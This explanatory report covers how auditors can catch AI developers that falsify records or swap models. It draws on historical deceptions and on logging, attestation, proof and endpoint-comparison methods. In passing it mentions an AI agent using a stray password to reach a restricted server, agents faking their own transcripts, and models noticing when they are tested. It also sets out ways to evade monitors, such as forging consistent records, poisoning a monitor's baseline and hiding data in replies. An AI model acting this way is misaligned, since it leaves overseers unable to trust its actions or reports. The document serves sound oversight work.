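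Between January and March 2010, the mine listed more than 75 hazardous conditions in one of its examination books and recorded only six as corrected. Some hazards were in none of the books, though an inspector might reasonably have thought that a mine admitting so much was hiding little. Investigators looked in one tunnel and found a single row of roof supports where the mine's approved plan required two. They also found that an examiner responsible for checking the air behind the coal face had a gas detector that nobody had switched on since 18 March.

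Advance warning helped the mine make its conditions match its paperwork during inspections. Federal law forbids advance notice of an inspection, but guards warned staff in time for them to redirect air to the section where the inspector was heading. This left less air for miners elsewhere. If staff could not fix a hazard in time, the foreman shut the section down, so the inspector never saw it producing coal. An inspector who measured the air would have found nothing to contradict a book that left out the low readings.

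The mine had also under-reported its accidents. For 2009 it reported a rate of 5.81 for accidents that caused miners to miss work, but MSHA audited the mine after the explosion and found a rate of 10.24, compared with 4.04 nationally. In its summary, MSHA says the mine had twice as many accidents as it reported, although the audited rate is about 76 per cent higher than the reported one.

MSHA inspectors spent more than 2,000 hours at the mine in the 15 months before the explosion, but the second set of books came to light only in the later investigation, which drew on 88,000 pages of documents and interviews with 269 people. An inspector who had obtained the production reports for a few random shifts might have noticed the difference much earlier. MSHA had an interest in blaming deception, because deception helped to explain why its own inspections had not prevented the disaster. But Page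 and colleagues reproduce dated entries from the internal reports, and a jury convicted the mine's head of security of lying about the warnings and ordering a miner to dispose of documents.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

Most of the hidden facts at Upper Big Branch were recorded on paper. In North Korea in 1992, inspectors instead used physical samples to contradict an official declaration.

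North Korea had agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it was not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and in May 1992 it gave the agency a list of its material. According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), officials declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. They said they had extracted it from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors had to verify that the list was correct and assess whether it was complete, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

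The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the sealed boxes where workers had handled the purified metal. Laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples. One test relied on the slow decay of plutonium-241 into another element, americium-241. Separation leaves nearly pure plutonium, so the americium starts to build up from almost nothing. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays each year, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 is roughly three times as high after three years as after one. Albright reports that the results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

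Another test compared the plutonium left in the waste with the separated plutonium. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they should have had the same mix of isotopes. The mixes differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods too. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been used for longer, or at higher power, than the declaration allowed, so it would have contained more plutonium.

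North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how the reactor had used its fuel. Albright found that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the sealed boxes. North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its claims.

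Satellite photographs provided another test of completeness, this one from outside the country. They showed what appeared to be two waste sites that North Korea had camouflaged shortly before the inspections began. Workers had covered one with earth and landscaped it. At the other, they had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-storey building, turning that floor into a basement. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen only one storey.

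The IAEA asked to return and take samples. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and the request relied on information from a third party. The agency answered that military status did not exempt a site, but it never got the access it wanted. In March 1993 North Korea announced it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its agreement.

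The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not show how much plutonium was undeclared. It might have been a few tens of grams if it came from a small research reactor, but it could have been several kilograms, enough for a bomb, if it came from the larger reactor. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the larger reactor without letting inspectors select the fuel rods that might have revealed the reactor's history.

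An auditor who finds 5.2 million unexplained chip-hours would similarly know that the account is incomplete but need the developer's cooperation to learn what is missing. The developer could refuse to open its records, citing trade secrecy as North Korea cited military secrecy. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give assessors any further information they request or explain their specific reason for withholding it. The auditor's report also doesn't have to find the developer guilty or innocent. The IAEA's board found that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons, without concluding that North Korea had diverted any.

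### When AI writes the records

Comparing records works partly because forging a consistent set by hand is slow and difficult, but AI is making such forgery much faster and easier. In 2026, several research groups built software that generates the records of imaginary companies, mainly so that others can test AI tools on realistic business data.

*OrgForge* (2026) describes a simulator that first generates events in a company, such as engineers leaving halfway through a project or a poorly documented system breaking. It then writes 15 kinds of record from a single log of these events. When an AI model instead wrote each document from the one before, invented facts spread without correction. In a test on ten incidents, text written from the shared log matched the events much more closely.

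*SynthCorp* (2026) applies a similar idea to business tables and memos, so that they agree on what changed and when. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) provides 83 generated companies, each with matching records across several business systems. Its software can also rebuild a company's records as of different dates.

A dishonest AI developer could adapt this method by removing an incident from the log of events and regenerating every record that followed from it. The forged records could have realistic variation, natural digits and plausible disagreements between colleagues, so statistical tests would be less useful. However, these simulators start with no records, while a real developer has to fit its forgeries around records that already exist. If the paging company still has the original alert, it will contradict the developer's records, and the contradiction will be clearer if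 those records are perfectly consistent with each other.

Some evidence also suggests that people are poor at spotting AI-edited documents. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to change the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents. They divided the resulting 134 forgeries among three experienced loan reviewers without telling them that anything was false. Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6 per cent) identified a real sign of the editing.

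The reviewers caught all 14 by noticing numbers that did not match. They caught nine of the 23 files with a mismatch inside the file, but only five of the 78 whose only mismatch was with another file, and none of the 31 without a mismatch. Some also complained about how certain bank statements looked, but the genuine originals had the same features. If an auditor recognised altered records only as often as these reviewers did, the 72 per cent chance in the earlier calculation would fall to about 12 per cent.

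The study was very small and included no unaltered files. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 each, and the researchers worked under the name of Scam.ai, a company with a commercial interest in detecting forgeries. The 10.6 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well a financial auditor with more time would do. The pattern of misses is more informative. Of the 132 files, 101 had a mismatch with another file, and the reviewers missed most of these mismatches, which software can search for systematically.

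Telling auditors to be more suspicious of how documents look could lead them to accuse more honest firms. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judging real receipts and lists wrongly called them synthetic 51.3 per cent of the time. They often pointed to creases, warping and uneven text, which are normal on a crumpled receipt.

Documented cases of this kind of fraud are harder to find than the tools for committing it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that image generators could produce realistic invoices, but that published warnings about invoice fraud do not link any documented case to a named image model. It also describes forged company announcements that circulated in China in April 2026, including a false notice that a firm was closing down. The shortage of cases is only mildly reassuring, because undetected forgeries are not reported.

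AI also makes checking faster. If a person takes ten minutes to trace one alert through the repair records and incident log, tracing 5,000 takes about 830 hours, which is why auditors rely on samples. Software can compare all 5,000 and leave the mismatches for a person to examine. If typing errors or clock differences cause 2 per cent of alerts to mismatch, that person has only about 100 false alarms to resolve. METR had trouble relying on AI agents to read OpenAI's transcripts, so the auditor has to control the software and test it on records with known errors.

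Being able to compare records easily helps most when one of them comes from outside the firm. AUASB's guidance suggests that an auditor who doubts a document should confirm it directly with the third party. At an AI developer, that means asking the paging company or cloud provider for its own copy, using contact details the auditor found independently. Direct contact matters because a developer that can fake a convincing set of alerts can also fake the supplier's covering email.

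## Can records be fixed in advance so that they cannot be rewritten?

A developer can safely forge a year of records only if nobody outside the company holds evidence of the originals. The developer can provide that evidence without handing over the records by regularly giving an outsider a short fingerprint of them. This commits the developer to one version of the records before anyone knows what an auditor will ask.

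A cryptographic hash function computes the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose a developer's incident log has three entries. The software hashes the text of the first entry to get its fingerprint. For each later entry, it hashes the text together with the previous entry's fingerprint. In October, someone changes the second entry to read "planned test of the login system". The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

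| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March: false alarm on a training server | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10 March: agent used a stray password to reach a restricted server | b402 | 19fa |
| 3 | 11 March: password replaced | e95d | 60c3 |

The third fingerprint changes even though nobody touched the third entry, because the software had hashed b402 together with that entry's text. If the developer sent e95d to the auditor in March, the auditor can recalculate the chain in October, get 60c3, and know that someone has changed the log. Deleting the second entry would also change the final fingerprint.

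The chain gives no protection if the developer keeps the only copy. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging tool of this kind, acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could alter an entry and recompute everything after it. Lodging the latest fingerprint with an outsider protects against this, but only once the outsider has received it. Sending fingerprints hourly instead of monthly reduces the time a developer has to rewrite an entry from up to a month to at most an hour.

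Fingerprints would be useful under the Illinois law, which lets developers stop auditors from copying documents. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the log, provided the software adds random characters to short entries so that nobody can confirm a guess at their text. A developer would therefore have little reason to stop an auditor from keeping one. Fingerprints also make it safer to reveal which records the auditor will sample. For example, if KPMG's staff had lodged a fingerprint on finishing each audit, the regulator could have detected the changes they made later.

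### Logs arranged as trees

An auditor may have to recalculate thousands of other entries to check one entry in a long chain. Public logs of web certificates avoid this. A certificate confirms a website's identity, and a fraudulent one can let an attacker impersonate a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out a standard for logging certificates publicly, so that website owners can spot any they did not request.

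The log software hashes each entry to produce a fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one fingerprint, called the root, remains. In a log of seven entries, the operator can prove that the fourth is included by supplying three fingerprints: one for the third entry, one for the first two combined, and one for the last three combined. The checker hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with each of these in turn, hashing each time, and should arrive at the root. With a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints. An auditor could use such proofs to check 200 alerts against a root received in March without seeing the rest of the log.

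A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, with new entries added only at the end. The operator also issues a signed, dated receipt when it accepts an entry. An engineer who reported an incident at an AI developer could keep the receipt as evidence against the company if the report later disappeared.

### Two logs that both look honest

These proofs show that entries have only been added to a given log, but the operator could be keeping two logs. A developer could maintain a second set of records this way, showing its engineers a log with 41 incidents and its auditor one with 40. Both logs would pass every test described so far unless someone compared their roots.

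Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. It remains unsolved on the web. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed "gossip" schemes to catch inconsistent logs, but that nobody has standardised or deployed one for certificates. Browsers typically require receipts from two logs, which helps, but certificate issuers choose which approved logs to use.

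Independent witnesses can prevent a log's operator from getting two conflicting versions accepted. Each witness stores the last root it saw from the log and signs a new one only if the operator proves that the new version extends the old. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and an auditor accepts only roots that at least eight have signed. Two conflicting versions would need at least 16 signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Requiring ten signatures would protect the auditor even if four witnesses were dishonest.

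transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 working witness devices held by trusted custodians. One team stands behind the whole network, however, so the devices are less independent than their number suggests. People also need to rely on the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, pointed out that an operator could show different logs to two groups that trusted entirely separate witnesses. An AI developer's engineers, its auditor and the state should therefore all check for signatures from the same witnesses.

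The computing required is unlikely to be an obstacle. Kong and colleagues built a prototype that could handle more than the world's current volume of new certificates while 32 outside monitors checked it, even if eight of them were dishonest. An AI developer's incident log would have far fewer entries. Brundage and colleagues require tamper-evident logs only at AAL-4, their highest assurance level, but a developer could start one for its incidents now and have more than a year of entries by the first Illinois audits in 2028.

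### Accounting for computing use

Unlike an incident log, compute accounting covers what a developer's chips were doing. It is meant to show that declared jobs explain nearly all the work the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a verifier re-runs parts of the declared jobs to confirm them, then adds up the confirmed work to see whether the chips could also have run undeclared jobs. The report rated this as moderately feasible within a year.

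Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could claim repetition that never happened and use the difference to hide a second run half the size of the first.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose fixing a record of a data centre's traffic in advance. Devices on every cable to the outside world would hash everything that passed. The verifier would keep the hashes, and the developer the data. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether a declared job had produced it. If the developer had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

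Nobody has yet tested the full device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also estimate that a large data centre could still hide 40 megabits of data a second in its models' ordinary replies, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. In an incident involving AI agents, the taps would preserve evidence of an attack on an outside company, but not of messages that agents exchanged inside the data centre.

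Another approach is to measure the electricity the chips use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one AI chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and then looked for deviations from it. The monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

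The monitor's weakness was the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches in that recording, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the fault. A developer that knows when the auditor will make the recording can tamper with it in this way. The experiment also used a very small model on a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whole data centres, but it relied on simulated data.

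### Tying a model to its training run

A developer may also need to prove how it trained a model, for example that it used only the data it declared. In an early method called proof-of-learning, the trainer saved snapshots of the model during training and the data used between them. A verifier then repeated a few stretches of the training to check that each snapshot led to the next. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers later found ways to forge logs that passed this check with less work than honest training.

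*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that fingerprints the model and the data at every update and adds the fingerprints to a hash chain. The software also repeats randomly chosen updates to check whether the declared method gives the recorded result. In a simplified example, repeating 1 per cent of updates gives about a 95 per cent chance of repeating at least one of 300 false updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

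That overhead would be tolerable, but the largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters. The fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate or alter it. Even a perfect record of one training run would not show that the developer had trained no other models.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a simpler scheme in which the developer signs a statement of the data, code and settings it used and ties it to the finished model's hash. This prevents the developer from presenting one model's statement as another's, but the developer can still sign a false statement.

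### Hardware that attests to what it ran

Some processors can produce a signed report of the software they have loaded, a process called attestation. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. An outsider can then confirm that a genuine chip loaded particular software by checking the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and comparing the hashes with those of published code.

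In August 2026 the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open format that uses attestation to record which software, policies and tools an AI agent ran with. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE software in ten weeks. The download count does not show how many companies use TRACE to record their agents' work.

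Attestation also makes secure enclaves possible. An enclave is a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the owner of the computer cannot read it. A developer can load a secret model and an auditor can load secret test questions without either seeing the other's material, so the developer cannot train the model on the questions.

Enclaves have improved quickly. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an obsolete model, and five rows of test data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 8 billion parameters, but its enclave could not use AI chips, so running the model there cost 21.7 times as much as running it normally on an AI chip.

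In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* the first test of a leading company's private model against another organisation's secret questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from MLCommons, an industry body that writes AI tests, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The researchers put the extra computing at under 5 per cent, citing an earlier Nvidia article, and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacle. The pilot used a single AI chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that also encrypts the links between chips, which larger models need.

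An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider unless the provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation report. Some of its code was also closed to inspection. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators therefore had to trust Google more. An auditor would need to verify the attestation report independently before relying on such a test to rule out deception.

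### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, but the proof takes far more computing than an enclave. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

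Their own method lets a developer prove how the finished model performs, but not how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, although these times cover only the main operations.

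In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. An auditor could check a proof in about 17 seconds, but generating one took 72 to 94 times as much work per chip as running the model normally. If a developer had to prove only one in every 1,000 replies, chosen at random, it would need roughly 7 to 9 per cent more computing.

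The developer would also have to serve customers a special version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way fully matched that version's preferred words. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

Auditors could apply the same mathematics to a developer's records. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its training data and model and later answers an auditor's questions about them with proofs. A developer could similarly prove that its committed incident log contained exactly 40 serious incidents without revealing any of them. The proof would still be valid if a 41st incident had occurred but was never logged.

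### Events that nobody entered

The main objection to all these methods is that they protect a record only after someone has made it. *AuditWeave* states that its log attests to what was recorded, "not to whether the recording faithfully reflected reality". Hashing the examination book at Upper Big Branch would not have exposed the hazards missing from it. Foremen had left them out from the start and had no need to alter the book later, so it would still have matched its hash.

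On the night an agent used a stray password, an AI developer's staff could record it as a planned test, and the log would preserve the lie. They might also leave out events they didn't know about. Perfect fingerprints could make matters worse if they led an auditor to ask fewer questions. Staff who know they can never amend an entry may also write less candidly.

Committing to records in advance makes lying harder because the developer has to do it sooner. Without fingerprints, it can wait until it knows the audit date, the auditor's questions and what outsiders have discovered before deciding which incidents to remove. If it fingerprints its records every hour, the people on duty have to decide almost at once, without knowing whether a company such as Hugging Face will publish contrary evidence a week later. If that happens, they can add a dated correction but can't replace the original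 entry. The decision also can't wait for a few trusted managers, so more people have to be willing to lie.

Developers can prevent some omissions by recording events automatically. A monitor could log each alert as it occurs and add a routine entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that switching it off would leave a gap. Attestation could show that the approved monitoring software was running. Automatic recording would have exposed the gas detector at Upper Big Branch that nobody had switched on for weeks, but not a working detector in the wrong tunnel, which would have sent an unbroken series of safe readings. Automatic records also depend on the AI developer's choice of which agents to monitor and what counts as an alert. Since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own transcripts, the software should record the commands that the servers received rather than the agents' own accounts.

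Comparing the log with outside records can reveal events that the monitor missed. This works better with a committed log, because the developer can't add a missing incident after learning that the auditor has asked a supplier for its copy of the record. However, the comparison can't reveal events that left traces only inside the company.

Inspecting the hardware can reveal systems that the developer left out of its records. Inspectors can count chips, check seals and look for cables that bypass the network taps. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that a developer could prove it had not trained a model above a size limit by accounting for the full capacity of its data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed device for this, a separate processor in a sealed case that would record an AI chip's work and destroy its own secret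 keys if anyone broke in.

Inspectors can examine only the buildings they know about, though, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computers from their design. Hardware checks are also much better at finding a secret training run than a brief incident. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but an agent that spends ten minutes reading files on a restricted server uses almost no extra computing. If no monitor raised an alert, the only evidence left may be what an engineer happened to notice.

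## How can an auditor tell that the model and practices on show are the real ones?

Besides examining records, auditors test the developer's model and watch its staff at work. A developer can give a false picture of either without forging a document. In the best-known deception of this kind, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years while polluting far more on the road.

### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

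A carmaker must show that a new car meets pollution limits before selling it in the United States. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They called the cars only A, B and C, but the makes are in slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019).

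The table shows emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

| Car | Official laboratory test | Road routes, lowest to highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.51 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | 0.05 to 0.41 |

The Volkswagen Jetta and Passat both passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed close to the limit except on the mountain route, which showed that a diesel car could do so in most ordinary driving.

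Thompson and colleagues checked the cars for fault codes and found none, and they took the laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens were working as intended. They suggested technical causes for the Passat's emissions, such as a catalyst that was too small, and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

Regulators then pressed Volkswagen, which first blamed a software problem and offered a recall. In September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that software in the cars detected official tests and turned on emissions controls that were otherwise inactive. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither the company's own follow-up tests nor the EPA's laboratory checks had indicated a problem. The EPA checked only a few dozen vehicles a year, but checking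 more the same way would probably not have helped, because the software turned on the controls in that kind of test. The road study revealed the problem by testing the cars under different conditions, on a budget that CAFEE puts at about $69,000.

Even a road test could have missed the problem on the wrong route, because the Passat met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on. A gap between test and road results also doesn't prove deception. Yacobucci notes that other makers' diesels exceeded the limits in real use, although at the time only Volkswagen was accused in the affair of using software to cheat emissions tests. The EPA had to establish why the gap existed before it could allege cheating. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency then added screening for such software to its routine oversight.

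The university did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone can get one. Anyone can also open an account and question a public AI model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test its internal models. A model may also behave differently in a test without any deceit by the developer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that models are becoming aware of when they are being evaluated. An auditor who finds that a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use therefore has to ask whether the developer caused the difference and whether it knew.

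### Llama 4 and the public leaderboard

Model substitution means showing an evaluator a different model or configuration from the one in use. The best-known episode resembling it came in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised a score that placed one of them, Maverick, second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released for download.

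Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but many readers assumed the score belonged to the released model. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It tightened its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the replies. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat and also performed well there. It separately denied a rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

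LMArena collected votes on whatever model a company submitted. This was not an audit, because LMArena had not undertaken to check Meta's claims and had no access to non-public information about how Meta built or used its models. Meta had also disclosed, though not prominently, that the version was experimental. The episode is therefore no evidence that Meta would deceive an auditor, but it shows how far an accurate score can mislead people about a different version with the same name. An auditor needs to record exactly which version and settings produced each result, then check that customers or staff use the same ones. Outsiders could make that comparison for Llama 4 because Meta had published the released model.

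### Comparing two endpoints

Even if the developer keeps its model secret, an auditor can compare the replies from two endpoints, the addresses where software sends its requests. For example, the auditor might compare the endpoint set up for the audit with the one that paying customers use. Most research on such comparisons concerns resellers, which offer access to another company's model and could save money by supplying a cheaper one.

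The same model can answer the same question differently each time because it generates its words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare how often each reply occurs. Suppose the customers' endpoint returns "blue" 600 times out of 1,000 when prompted to pick a colour. If the audit endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, it should return "blue" about 30 times out of 50. A count of 27 would be unremarkable, but a count of 15 or lower would occur by chance in only about one in 60,000 batches of 50 prompts.

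*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind for longer replies. It checks whether each possible reply to a prompt is equally likely from both endpoints. The auditor collects about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from each endpoint, then counts how often two replies have the same word or word fragment in the same position. If replies from one endpoint resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other, the models or their settings probably differ. The auditor can estimate how large a gap chance could produce by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and repeating the count each time.

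Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. In simulations, its median detection rate was 77.4 per cent for models compressed to save computing or altered to leave a hidden watermark in their text. Complete swaps were easier to detect. A harder version of the test, which compared characters, caught every swap except some between Llama models, where the rate fell to about 75 per cent.

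In the summer of 2024, researchers tested whether 31 commercial endpoints offering Llama models matched the versions Meta had published, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints differed from Meta's version as much as a different model would. But failing did not show that a provider was dishonest, because the provider may have compressed the model or implemented a setting incorrectly.

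More recent work uses much shorter replies. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. They first collected 1,000 answers to each of five questions from a trusted endpoint, then compared these with 50 answers to each from the suspect endpoint. They tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 recent models with another. For the four claimed models they studied more closely, the test gave the correct verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time, averaged over honest service and all 15 possible substitutes. The 250 requests cost less than five cents.

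If the test finds a difference, a similar calculation can suggest which model is answering. In simulations, Miao and colleagues identified the substitute 98 per cent of the time from only five answers per question, provided it was among the 15 candidates. They could also estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute, with a typical error below two percentage points using 500 answers per question. An auditor could use this estimate to check a developer's claim that it sends only 10 per cent of requests to a backup model at busy times.

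### What a match or a mismatch means

A mismatch may come from changed settings on the same model. Miao and colleagues changed the instructions and settings of four models without replacing them. Under the largest changes, GPT-6 Sol failed every comparison. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 per cent of comparisons after minor changes, and it still passed all of them after certain large ones. Such failures are a nuisance to someone checking a reseller but more useful to an auditor of a developer, because an extra instruction to be cautious during the audit would also be a form of substitution. But the test would not reliably reveal every such instruction, and it cannot distinguish a changed instruction from a changed model.

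Text alone is also weak evidence when the models differ only slightly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to distinguish replies by full models from those by compressed versions, but the software did no better than guessing. Gao's test had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting compression in the smaller models they tried. Asking a model to identify itself helped little, since the models gave at most a family name and a maker. The probabilities a model assigns to each word were stronger evidence, but several companies did not supply them to customers. An auditor can make access to these probabilities a condition of the audit.

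Reseller studies have a trusted endpoint for comparison, usually the one run by the company that made the model. In an audit of that company, the company controls both endpoints, so the auditor should collect the comparison replies through ordinary customer accounts opened without the company's help. For an internal model, the auditor could ask several engineers to put the questions through their everyday tools, or compare the replies with ones the company logged months earlier. Hardware attestation, where available, can tie an endpoint to a particular model file.

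Even a good match covers only the requests in the sample. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, applied Gao's method to three unofficial resellers and warned that passing does not certify that a provider serves the right model. Miao and colleagues say that the result depends on whether the sampled requests represent ordinary service. The auditor's questions should therefore resemble real work and come from several accounts over several weeks.

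The auditor can keep repeating the comparison after the visit. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and recommend continuous automated checks for changes in a model's behaviour. Because false alarms add up over repeated tests, a monthly check needs a stricter threshold than 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 11 per cent. A real change that coincides with an announced update is no cause for suspicion, but one that appears in the week after the auditors leave, without an announced update, needs an explanation.

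### Detecting a false response without a reference

Goyal and colleagues studied whether an auditor who has no trusted replies for comparison can tell if a response is real. In an invented example, an auditor asks how a bank's model would treat one loan applicant, and the bank reports the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite result.

Researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers that took five numbers and answered yes or no. For each input, they prepared the classifier's genuine response and a false one, which the classifier had given to a different input. They chose the second input to resemble the first but produce the opposite answer with similar confidence. They trained a separate program to detect the false responses and tested it on classifiers and inputs not used in its training. Its score was the probability that it rated a false response as more suspicious than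 a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect detector would score 1.

With only the yes-or-no answers, the detector scored about 0.50, however many questions it had or however large it was. Goyal and colleagues then gave it more information about how each classifier had reached its answer:

| Information added | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Raw score behind the yes or no | 0.08 |
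| Last internal layer, nearest the answer | 0.06 |
| Middle internal layer | Almost none |
| First internal layer, nearest the input | 0.05 |

These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from perfect, although it includes detectors trained on very few questions. The first layer probably helped because it still carried details of the input that later layers had lost. Asking more questions improved the results up to about 100 per classifier, especially when the detector had access to the internal layers, but increasing the number to 1,400 added little. Extra computing power rarely helped once the detector was larger than the smallest size.

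The endpoint tests succeeded using only text because Gao and Miao had genuine replies from the advertised model, whereas Goyal's detector had to classify responses from unfamiliar classifiers without any. To establish that a response is genuine, an auditor needs either a trustworthy sample for comparison or access to the model's internals. Internal access matters less for some other tasks. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently classifiers treated two groups of people, more questions and computing power helped much more than seeing the internal layers. An auditor restricted to a model's answers can therefore measure its average behaviour quite well but may still be unable to tell whether the developer reported the real answers.

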